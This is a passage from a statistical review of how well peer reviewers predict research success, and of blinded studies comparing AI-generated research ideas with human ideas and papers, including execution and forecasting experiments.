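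The narrower range of scores among accepted papers may account for some of that contrast. If scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter of papers has only about two thirds of the spread of the other three quarters, so equally good judgment would have produced a correlation of about 0.15 among the accepted papers. The observed correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so reviewers were probably worse at ranking the accepted papers.

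Two other ratings correlated more strongly with the citations of accepted papers than the quality score did. Reviewers' ratings of whether a paper might have a major impact correlated with citations at 0.16, and their confidence in their own reviews correlated at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations.

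Reviewers may also do badly at predicting citations because they aren't trying to. Teplitskiy and Bakanic (2016) found no significant relationship between scores and citations for 167 articles in the *American Sociological Review*. Clancy reports that only about 6% of the reviewers' negative comments were about the choice of topic, which presumably has a large effect on impact. Most comments gave general impressions or discussed whether the argument was sound.

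*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) and *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) report figures for other machine-learning conferences. The latter also cites a study by Tran and colleagues (2020).

| Source | Conference | Correlation, accepted papers | Correlation, rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
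| Cortes and Lawrence | NeurIPS 2014 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Tran and colleagues | ICLR 2020 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| *Automatic Evaluation Metrics* | ICLR, up to 2023 | 0.15 | – |
| *Automatic Evaluation Metrics* | NeurIPS 2021–2023 | 0.09–0.10 | – |
| *Comparative Evaluation* | ICLR | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The last row is the most favorable to reviewers, but it covers only 126 papers in total, all of which had at least one citation. If about half of them were accepted, the 0.43 could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction, whereas the 0.15 for ICLR comes from 4,920 papers.

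Wang's study of 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024 shows where the useful information in a set of reviews lies. Some funders have tried or proposed a "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang asked which rejected papers a conference should have taken if it had had 10% more places. The papers with the highest average scores ended up 7.75 percentile points higher in the citation rankings than papers with one unusually keen supporter. Choosing papers for their lone supporter was about as good as a lottery. Unlike the earlier study of 227 funded applications, Wang's sample contains many papers that badly divided their reviewers, and a single reviewer's enthusiasm still added nothing clear to the average score. (Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers.)

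*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that authors' rankings of their own ICML 2023 submissions separated highly cited papers from the rest better than reviewers' scores did. The two most-cited papers had middling scores from reviewers, but their authors had ranked both first. Authors know things about their work that reviewers can't see. They may also promote their favourite papers harder, which would make their predictions partly come true.

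### Why predictive validity is so hard to measure

A rejected paper can appear elsewhere, but a rejected grant proposal often describes a study that no one will ever do, so its score can't be compared with an outcome. Simon Wessely has argued that such studies are lost, and *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review* (2025) repeats the point. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) looked at 39,337 NIH applications and found that 97% of the funded ones had scores of 30 or better. They use a test for selecting trainee pilots to show that a correlation can be much weaker when only the top scorers are included. Test scores correlated with success in training at 0.64 overall, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores.

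The same thing must have happened to the NIH figures. The 1% of variation that Fang and colleagues found corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 among the best-scoring fifth of applications. If scores follow a bell curve and the same trend holds for applications with worse scores, the correlation for all applications would be about 0.19, which still leaves more than 95% of the variation unexplained. Nobody can check whether the trend holds, because the NIH funds so few applications with poor scores.

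Comparing funded projects with rejected ones doesn't solve the problem, because funding itself produces research. If a panel awarded grants at random, the winners would still publish more than the losers, and the panel's choices would appear to predict success. Similarly, publication in a prestigious journal can itself attract citations. Li and Agha avoided this difficulty by studying only funded grants, but doing so restricts the range of scores.

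Even among funded grants, researchers often carry out a different project from the one the panel scored. Lindner and Nakamura found that NIH institutes funded about 15% of their grants out of order, choosing applications they thought were better than the scores suggested. The institutes also negotiated changes, and cut budgets and durations more when scores were worse. This selection makes funded grants with poor scores look better than typical applications with similar scores, while the smaller budgets make them look worse.

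Citations are also a flawed measure of success. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists choose what to cite largely to persuade their readers. Studies with striking positive results get more citations than equally relevant studies without them, and some findings with over 1,000 citations could not be reproduced. Papers in popular fields get more citations whatever their quality, and *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) adds that prestige can raise citations through visibility, networks and resources.

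These faults bias the results in different directions. Random variation in citations makes reviewers look less perceptive than they are, as the attenuation formula shows. But if reviewers and later readers both favor fashionable topics or famous names, scores will predict citations even if neither reflects merit. Lindner and Nakamura conclude that a proper test would require funding projects chosen at random from the whole range of scores. In 2015 they wrote that nobody had done this.

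### Do reviewers mark down novel ideas?

Boudreau and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and assigned proposals to reviewers at random. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 of the 150 proposals. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. Random assignment makes the second result more convincing. Funders normally choose reviewers to fit the proposal, so differences between proposals could be mistaken for an effect of expertise. Experts may notice more problems in work they know well.

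Guthrie and colleagues' review reached a similar conclusion. According to Wang's summary, it found that the clearest documented effect of grant review is a bias against innovative work.

Evidence from journals is more favourable to reviewers. Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) studied submissions to 49 journals and found that they were more likely to accept novel manuscripts than conventional ones. Reviewer disagreement was about the same at all levels of novelty. At ICLR, *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found no relationship between review scores and a measure of how much a paper later disrupted its field. Rejected papers were slightly more common than accepted ones among the most disruptive tenth, but the two groups were equally disruptive on average. Reviewers therefore seem more indifferent to disruptive work than biased against it.

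The difference may arise because journal reviewers can see whether a new idea worked, while grant reviewers have to guess. If so, the grant results are the ones that apply to research ideas nobody has carried out yet. Giving novel proposals lower scores may also be reasonable, since new approaches often fail. It is a mistake only if such projects turn out better than their scores imply, and Boudreau and colleagues could not test this because they studied only the scores.

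### How much does the text of a proposal matter?

Grant reviewers normally see who is applying, so their scores reflect judgments of both the idea and the person. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions* (2024) describes a field experiment in which Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt tried to separate the two. They worked with the Dutch Research Council during the first round of a 2018 competition for early-career awards of €800,000 in the social sciences and humanities. Two regular panelists assessed each of the 182 applications, and the council recruited 41 "shadow" panelists to assess them again. About half of the shadow panelists saw the CV and the full proposal, while the others saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary.

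If the full text contains useful information, shadow panelists who read it should agree more with the regular panelists, who had all read it. Shadow panelists who read the full text agreed with the regular panelists on which of two applications was better 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% for those who saw only the summary. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

The panelists also gave separate scores for the researcher and for the proposed research, and these are more revealing. When both panelists had read the full proposals, they agreed on which researcher was better 59.7% of the time, but on which proposal was better only 53.4% of the time. For scores that follow a bell curve, these percentages can be converted into correlations between two panelists with

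correlation = sin(π × (agreement − 0.5))

which gives 0.30 for the researcher, 0.11 for the proposal and 0.28 for the overall score. The overall figure is similar to the reliability of single reviewers in Austria and Norway. Much of that reliability may therefore come from the CV.

However, the experiment was small. The 53.4% comes from 367 comparisons, many involving the same panelists, so it could be off by several points in either direction. Simsek and colleagues acknowledge they could have missed a modest effect of the text. They also point out that CVs may count for more in a competition for individual awards, and that shadow panelists may have been less careful because their scores didn't affect the awards. Everyone had at least a summary, so the result concerns the value of the details, not of the idea itself.

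Some evidence suggests that wording also matters. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng et al., 2024) found that proposals with more promotional language were up to twice as likely to be funded, and that such language was also associated with more citations later. But these are mostly correlations, and researchers with strong ideas may write about them more confidently.

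A blinded rating of an AI system's idea is roughly the reverse of the Dutch experiment, because raters see a text and no CV. Evidence from ordinary grant review probably overstates how well these raters can predict success. Controlling for applicants' publications reduced Li and Agha's difference in citations by roughly a quarter, and reviewers may know things about a scientist that a publication count does not capture, such as a reputation for careful work. In ordinary review, the applicant also carries out the project, so reviewers who judge the applicant are partly predicting how well the work will be done. Raters of an anonymous AI proposal do not know who will run the experiment.

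The length of the proposal matters too. For most of the period that Li and Agha studied, an NIH application ran to 25 pages, and a whole panel discussed it before the final vote. The AI safety researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* read one page per proposal.

Hiding the author's name prevents raters from rewarding a famous one. They might also read the text more carefully, which the Dutch experiment can't rule out because no panelist read a proposal without a CV. Testing an idea directly could also measure its success with less noise than citations do, which would raise the correlation between ratings and measured success. Still, it would be surprising if ratings of anonymous one-page ideas predicted success much better than NIH panels do.

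## What have blinded comparisons of AI and human research ideas found?

Experts preferred AI ideas in one large blinded comparison and human work in another. In 2024, reviewers found AI ideas more novel than ideas that researchers had written for the study. In 2026, reviewers rated AI proposals below papers that researchers had already finished and released. The human work was very different in the two studies, which probably explains much of the contrast.

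### AI ideas against ideas written to order

Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Each received $300 for writing one research idea within ten days, and the five with the best-rated ideas received another $1,000 each. Every idea proposed a new way of prompting language models and addressed one of seven topics, such as coding, safety or factuality. Each human idea had an AI counterpart on the same topic, so reviewers' tastes in topics could not favour either side.

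The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. The system looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, and ranked the remaining 200 or so by comparing them in pairs. Si also hand-picked a third set of 49 ideas from the system's output, 17 of which were also in the AI set. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and Si then checked that the human ideas had kept their content. The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four per idea.

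| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated every review as a separate data point, averaged the reviews of each idea, or compared each reviewer's scores only with that reviewer's other scores. The difference was moderate in size. If scores follow a bell curve, a random review of an AI idea has a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea about 62% of the time. For the overall score, the figure is 53%, and the difference was not significant.

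Feasibility did not clearly differ either. The AI ideas scored 0.27 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher, which is too wide to show that the ideas were equally feasible.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI ideas, by contrast, were the system's top picks from a large pool. The study therefore shows that a 2024 model, with a lot of filtering, could produce ideas that experts found more novel than a typical researcher's idea written to a deadline. (The advantage narrowed when researchers later carried out the ideas.)

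### How far those reviewers agreed

Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of all ideas. The other half agreed with these rankings 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is low for a fairly easy test, since it leaves out the ideas in the middle, which are the hardest to tell apart.

For comparison, Si and colleagues report reviewer agreement of 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR 2024. They suggest that reviewers agree less about ideas because they can't see results. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the conferences in other ways. Most of the ideas had only two reviews, so each half of the panel was one reviewer, whereas half of a conference panel is often two. ICLR reviewers also discuss the papers, which brings their scores closer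 together.

The NeurIPS figure of 66.0% may be a different measure. It appears to compare the decisions of two full committees on all papers, rather than those of half-panels on the best and worst. In the 2021 experiment, each committee accepted 49% of the papers that the other accepted and rejected about 85% of the papers that the other rejected. Those two percentages average 67%, which is close to 66.0%.

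The ICLR figure can be made roughly comparable to the one for ideas. If scores follow a bell curve, and the second half of the reviewers "agrees" when it puts an idea on the same side of the median as the first half did, then the 56.1% for ideas corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between the halves, and the 71.9% for ICLR to about 0.42. If each half of an ICLR panel had two reviewers, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of about 0.27 for single reviewers. Reviewers of ideas still agreed less, but the gap is smaller than it first appears.

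Two other groups have reanalysed the novelty scores for the 49 human and 49 AI ideas, leaving out the set that Si chose by hand. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Ideation Space*, found that two reviewers gave the same idea exactly the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. With scores this spread out, chance alone would produce exact matches about 16% of the time and scores within one point about 44% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24 or 0.26, depending on how the distance between scores is measured.

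*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) split its reviewers in half 2,000 times and found an average correlation of 0.262 between the two halves' novelty scores. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies a reliability of 0.415 for an idea's average novelty score, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.61. For feasibility, the correlation was only 0.123 and the interval for the average score's reliability includes zero, so the reviewers may well have agreed no more than chance would produce about which ideas were feasible.

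Some of the agreement on novelty comes from the gap in scores between AI and human ideas. If all reviewers give AI ideas an extra 0.8 points, for good reasons or bad, their scores for a mixed set of ideas will correlate a little even if they agree on nothing else. This effect accounts for a little under a fifth of the 0.262.

### AI proposals against published papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can anticipate what researchers will do next. Six models with access to the literature up to the end of 2025 wrote proposals in four areas of computer science, including code generation and automated research. Zhong and colleagues compared more than 90,000 of these proposals with 11,566 papers released between January and August 2026.

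A language model summarised each document's problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and another judged which of these parts matched between documents. The baseline was how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that baseline for the literature they cited, but only 18% for their ideas.

AI systems often identified the same problems as researchers but rarely proposed the same solutions. For example, some large language models consist of many "expert" sub-networks, and fetching the right ones from memory takes time. In one human paper, researchers retrained the part of the model that chooses between experts so that it would reuse recent ones. An AI proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and try to predict which experts it would need.

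A good idea can fail to match a human idea because nobody has had it yet, and Zhong and colleagues say that a low match does not by itself mean low quality. Of the six models in their study, reviewers gave the lowest ratings to proposals from Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which matched the most human ideas, and the highest to those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which matched far fewer.

These ratings come from a blinded review in which eleven people assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers, with two reviews per document. Llama 4 Scout is the oldest of the six models and did much worse than the others, so the last column shows the gap without it.

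| Average score, from 0 to 100 | 2026 papers | AI proposals | Gap | Gap without Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 11.3 | 6.3 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 20.3 | 17.4 |

The AI proposals trailed the papers least in presentation and most in expected success. Reviewers typically gave a proposal a 30–50% chance of success and a paper closer to 50–70%. When Llama 4 Scout was excluded, the proposals scored slightly higher than the papers on presentation and nearly the same on contribution, but the gap in expected success hardly shrank.

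However, a finished paper has its greatest advantage on expected success. Researchers seldom write up a method that failed, so most of the human ideas had already worked when tested, while the AI proposals were all untested. Reviewers also saw each document's abstract, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked. A fairer comparison would use proposals that researchers wrote before doing the work, including those they later gave up.

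The blinding was also weak. Reviewers judged the work to be AI-generated in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals and 39% of their reviews of human papers. With equal numbers of each, a reviewer who thought a document was AI-generated was right about 69% of the time. In the study by Si and colleagues, judges who made the same guess did no better than chance. Some reviewers may have marked proposals down because they recognised them as AI-generated, but we can't tell from the scores how much this mattered.

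In Zhong and colleagues' study, AI proposals that matched no human paper trailed unmatched human papers by 26 points in expected success, while matched proposals trailed their human counterparts by 15. Reviewers don't seem to simply distrust unfamiliar ideas, because they rated unmatched human papers slightly higher than matched ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than good ideas that researchers had overlooked. This conclusion rests on the reviewers' forecasts, as nobody carried out the proposals.

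All six models were open-weight or low-cost, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger models might do better. Each model's scores also come from only 32 reviews, too few to rank the models with much confidence.

### Votes between AI systems

*Ideation Arena* compares AI systems by expert preference. It includes no human ideas, so it can't show whether AI ideas are better or worse than human ones. It covers 14 language models and five research agents, which are programs that have a model draft, criticise and revise a proposal. Each agent ran on two different models, making 24 systems in all.

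For each task, *Ideation Arena* gave AI systems the titles and abstracts of the works cited by a real paper and asked them to propose a new method without looking anything else up. One of 105 computer science researchers then compared two anonymous proposals for the same task and chose the better one, called it a tie, or said that both were bad. *Ideation Arena* converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. GPT-5.1 came first with 1,294 points and GPT-4o had 830, which implies that GPT-5.1 would win about 94% of comparisons between the two.

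*Ideation Arena* repeatedly dropped half of the raters at random and found that its ranking was stable, with an average correlation of 0.98 between the new rankings and the original. Most systems had around 500 votes, so differences between individual raters largely averaged out, but any bias the raters shared would remain.

Agreement on individual pairs is much less clear. For 3,888 pairs with at least two raters, *Ideation Arena* gives 56.8% agreement on overall quality and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. These numbers don't fit together. Across all votes, 44.4% went to the proposal on one side, 45.0% to the other, and 10.6% were ties (including "both bad"). Two people voting at random in those proportions would give the same answer 41% of the time. If 56.8% is the share of identical answers, then

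alpha ≈ (0.568 − 0.411) / (1 − 0.411) = 0.27

An alpha of 0.61 would require the raters to give the same answer about 77% of the time. Even if a tie counts as halfway between the two choices, alpha couldn't exceed about 0.39. *Ideation Arena* also mentions treating ties as half a vote for each side. If it computed the 56.8% agreement rate that way, chance agreement is about 51% and the chance-corrected figure falls to 0.13. These calculations all assume that the pairs with several raters had the usual share of ties. *Ideation Arena* gives no formula for its alpha, so the 56.8% is the safer number to use.

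If two raters knew only which systems wrote the proposals, and each voted independently with the win probabilities implied by the Elo ratings, they would give the same answer about 54% of the time, assuming the usual number of ties. Counting ties as half a vote for each side would raise their agreement to about 63%, which is higher than the 56.8% reported for the real raters. The 56.8% is therefore probably the share of identical answers. It is only slightly above 54%, which suggests that raters mostly agreed about which systems are better in general, and much less about the merits of particular ideas.

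*Ideation Arena* describes its expert agreement as comparable with that of earlier studies, such as the one by Si and colleagues. Agreement was 56.8% in *Ideation Arena* and 56.1% in the earlier study, but the level expected by chance was 50% in the earlier study and probably 41% in *Ideation Arena*. Small pilots with four experts each had agreement of 54% in biology and 56% in physics.

### Comparing the agreement figures

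Two other studies measured agreement on AI-written proposals. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had four models write proposals that state in advance which result would prove them wrong. Three senior undergraduates in computer science then chose the better proposal in each of 90 pairs, so the study does not really measure expert agreement. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had two experts score 50 proposals from nine AI systems.

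| Source | What people judged | Measure | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Human and AI ideas | Half-panels agree on the top and bottom quarters | 56.1% | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues, *Navigating Ideation Space* | Novelty of the same ideas | Identical scores | 19.6% | about 16% |
| Liu and colleagues, *Navigating Ideation Space* | Novelty of the same ideas | Scores within one point | 49.1% | about 44% |
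| Liu and colleagues, *Navigating Ideation Space* | Novelty of the same ideas | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24–0.26 | 0 |
| Yu and colleagues | Novelty of the same ideas | Correlation between half-panels | 0.262 | 0 |
| Yu and colleagues | Feasibility of the same ideas | Correlation between half-panels | 0.123 | 0 |
| *Ideation Arena* | Pairs of AI ideas | Same choice | 56.8% | about 41% |
| Wang and colleagues | Pairs of AI ideas | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.238 | 0 |
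| Liu and colleagues, *IdeaScientist* | AI proposals | Correlation between two experts | 0.56 | 0 |

Ranking these studies by the size of their results would be a mistake, because the size depends on the statistic used. The four rows about novelty all describe the same reviews, yet they run from 19.6% to 49.1% and from 0.24 to 0.26.

*IdeaScientist* has the highest correlation, but its proposals came from nine systems, some probably much weaker than others, and a wide range of quality tends to raise a correlation. Correlation also ignores differences in leniency, which alpha counts as disagreement. With 50 proposals and a single pair of experts, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.73.

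Raters also judged different things in different studies. Reviewers in the 2024 study agreed more about novelty than about feasibility, so the same people could look more reliable in a study that reported only novelty than in one that reported only feasibility.

Apart from *IdeaScientist*, the trustworthy chance-corrected agreement figures are between about 0.1 and 0.3. A single grant reviewer's reliability is also roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so experts seem to agree about AI ideas no more than they do about grant proposals, and perhaps a little less. Combined votes can still separate systems that differ a lot. The undergraduates in Wang and colleagues' study often disagreed, but their majority votes put the same two models above the other two every time the researchers resampled the data.

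### AI-written papers in peer review

Conference acceptance is also a form of expert preference. Reviewers usually don't know who wrote a paper, and they decide whether it is better than others competing for the same places. Unlike people rating ideas, they can see the results of the research.

The best-known case is *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada and colleagues, 2025), a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that produces ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. The team chose three of its papers and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper averaged 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, while the other two scored too low. The team withdrew the high-scoring paper, as planned.

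This result shows that an AI-written paper can satisfy workshop reviewers, but three submissions are too few to estimate how often. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so three typical human papers would have had at most one acceptance about 22% of the time. A much weaker system, whose papers each had a 13% chance, would still have had at least one acceptance about a third of the time. People also chose which papers to submit, so the success rate for everything the system wrote was probably lower than one in three. The NeurIPS experiments also showed that any single decision depends partly on luck.

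AI systems have since had papers accepted at more selective venues. Later in 2025, the company Intology announced that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. Zhong and colleagues also point to Agents4Science, a conference for papers by AI authors. AI systems did much of the reviewing there, so an acceptance is weaker evidence of what human experts prefer. An acceptance rate at any of these venues can be interpreted only if the developers also report how many papers the system wrote, how many they submitted, and who chose which ones to submit.

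## Do the ideas that experts prefer work better when they are carried out?

There is little evidence that the ideas experts prefer work better when they are carried out. Only one large study seems to have followed research ideas from blind ratings to finished experiments. Experts in that study preferred AI ideas to human ideas at first, but the preference disappeared after other researchers spent about 100 hours carrying out each idea.

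### The execution study

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out ideas from the 2024 comparison. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it. Random assignment kept people from picking the ideas they thought best. Of the 66 researchers who started, 43 finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ideas. (One project ended because the idea was too vague, and the other dropouts left for personal reasons.)

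The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from either, read the papers and the code and wrote 181 reviews.

| Average score, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Change | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
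| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

After the ideas were carried out, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Reviewers' initial effectiveness scores had been about right on average for the human ideas, but nearly two points too high for the AI ideas. A bias shared by reviewers and linked to whether an idea came from an AI or a human would produce this pattern.

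Once the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas lost their earlier lead and scored lower than the human ideas on every measure, but the study was too small to tell whether they were actually worse. The human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty when each review was counted as a separate data point, but none of the differences was significant when each idea was counted once. The second analysis is safer because several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

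Both groups averaged below 4 on the overall scale, where a 4 means that a paper is acceptable but not good enough for a major AI conference.

Chance probably exaggerated the fall. The 24 AI ideas in the execution study had an average overall score of 5.38 beforehand, compared with 4.85 for the 49 AI ideas in the original comparison. Some of the 24 had presumably been given generous raters, an advantage they would lose with new reviewers. In the worst case, luck explains the whole difference, and the averages of the full 2024 sets are the right starting point. Measured from those averages, the gap between AI and human ideas still moves against the AI ideas by 0.97 points for novelty, 1.23 for excitement, 1.00 for effectiveness and 0.73 overall, which is more than half of the reported shift on every measure.

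### Scores before and after

If experts can foresee which individual ideas will work, the ideas that score better beforehand should also score better after they are carried out. Si and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two scores separately for AI and human ideas.

| Correlation between scores before and after | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
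| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

All of these correlations are compatible with zero, but they are very imprecise. With 24 ideas, an observed correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.32. With 19 ideas, an observed correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true one from −0.32 to 0.57.

Unreliable ratings could produce much of this on their own. The 56.1% agreement among the original reviewers implies a reliability of only about 0.21 for an idea's average score. If a single reviewer of a finished paper has a reliability of 0.3, as at NeurIPS, the average of four has a reliability of about 0.63. The attenuation formula then gives

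highest expected correlation = √(0.21 × 0.63) ≈ 0.36

so even experts with perfect foresight would have shown a correlation of only about 0.36. Experts with moderate foresight, for a true correlation of 0.5, would have shown about 0.18. Combining the two groups' overall scores gives a correlation of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.33. Perfect foresight is therefore unlikely, but the data can't distinguish moderate foresight from none.

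Noise doesn't explain the fall in the AI average nearly as well, because apart from the chance variation described above, random errors in individual ratings largely cancel out when averaged over 24 ideas.

The measure of success was another set of expert opinions. These reviewers could see results, so their opinions were better informed, but they still cared about much besides whether the method worked. Their overall scores correlated almost as strongly with novelty (0.62) as with effectiveness (0.65).

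### Did the researchers change the ideas?

A good idea can fail because somebody carried out a worse version of it. Si and colleagues therefore made the researchers list every change they wanted to make, and allowed changes to the experiments but not to the proposed method. The AI ideas had 3.1 changes on average and the human ideas 2.9. Typical changes were using a different dataset, switching to a newer model or supplying a missing prompt. One AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. When reviewers compared the papers with the original ideas, they scored faithfulness at 6.4 for AI ideas and 6.5 for human ones. Both groups had the same average score for code quality.

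For six AI ideas and no human ones, the researchers replaced the planned human evaluation of language models' output with automatic evaluation to save time and money. This could matter a lot for a single idea. In 2024, one reviewer praised a plan to have native speakers assess a prompting method for different cultures. After the idea was carried out, another reviewer complained that there had been no human evaluation. But when Si and colleagues left out the six ideas, the average fall in the AI ideas' overall score was slightly larger, at 2.01 points instead of 1.98.

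The researchers also spent less time on AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas. Si and colleagues attribute the difference to the small sample. Spending less time might have hurt the AI ideas, although the researchers working on them reported being more familiar with their topics.

Si and colleagues' explanation is that reviewers judge ideas and papers differently. Reviewers of an idea often assumed that the method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did. Reviewers of the finished papers looked at the results, and noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that hardly anyone had mentioned when reviewing the ideas. This is surely part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the scores of AI ideas fell so much further. Reviewers applied the same stricter standard to human ideas, whose scores for excitement and effectiveness barely moved.

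### Would newer models do better?

The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, and today's models are far more capable. The human and AI ideas were all about prompting. Such ideas are unusually easy to test, and experts might be better or worse at judging ideas that need new data or months of training.

No one seems to have repeated the study with newer models. Zhong and colleagues used newer models, including four released in 2026, but their reviewers only predicted whether the ideas would succeed.

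A repeat would be much cheaper if AI systems could do the experiments, and there have been two partial attempts at this. *HARPA* (2025) describes a system that writes research proposals. Users rated its proposals slightly higher overall than a baseline system's, but the difference was not significant. An AI agent then tried to carry out each proposal five times, and it succeeded 20 times with HARPA's proposals and 11 times with the baseline's. The experiments showed a larger difference than the ratings did, but a proposal can succeed in this test because it is easy for the agent to program.

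The second attempt shows that whether an idea gets run at all depends heavily on which model implements it. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 successfully ran 84% of its own ideas for improving a reinforcement-learning method, while GPT-5 ran only 42% of the same ideas. Newer models can produce ideas that work, since the best of 50 from the open-weight model Qwen3-235B beat the baseline both on this task and on training a small language model. But the experiment did not include blind ratings by experts, so it can't show whether the ideas that experts prefer work better.

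### Experts as forecasters

Another way to test experts' foresight is to ask them which of two ideas will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of methods that researchers had already compared in conference papers. Forecasters read a description of each method, without the results, and predicted which had done better on more of the tests. This question has a right answer, unlike the question of which idea is more exciting.

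Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs in total. About two thirds of the researchers had published on their assigned topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote of the five experts was right on 48.9% of the pairs, about what random guessing would achieve. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of earlier research and combined it with a tool for finding related papers. This system was right on 64.4% of the pairs.

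These percentages mean that the experts were right on 22 of the 45 pairs and the system on 29. The experts' true accuracy on pairs like these could be from about 34% to 64%, so they may be able to predict better than chance. If the system's mistakes were unrelated to the experts', its lead of seven pairs is only about one and a half standard errors. A larger test could easily find a smaller lead, or none.

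Two other numbers make the experts look better than they should:

- The experts agreed with their own group's majority vote 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with agreement at NeurIPS. But each expert's vote is part of the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time. A figure of 75.1% means that two experts chose the same method in about 55–63% of cases.
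- The best expert on each topic was right on 60.0% of the pairs. Wen and colleagues chose these experts after seeing how they had done on the same pairs, so luck helped them. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would be right on about 69% on average.

The test may also have been unusually hard for the experts. The 45 pairs seem to have been more difficult than most, since the trained system did better, at 77%, on the full set of 1,585 test pairs. Both methods in a pair had also been good enough to appear in a paper, so the experts never had to tell a promising idea from a hopeless one. Reviewers are better at spotting bad papers than at ranking good ones, and the same may be true of forecasters.

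Wen and colleagues also tried their system on ideas from the execution study. It correctly predicted whether an idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%. With so few cases, that is not clearly better than chance.

In BrainBench (2024), an earlier test of the same kind in neuroscience, language models beat human experts too. The forecasters saw a published abstract and a version with altered results, and had to identify the original. Wen and colleagues consider this much easier than comparing two separate ideas, and report that even a small model could get over 80% right after some training. Identifying a study's real results is also quite different from choosing which study to do.

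### Novelty ratings in MLRC-Bench

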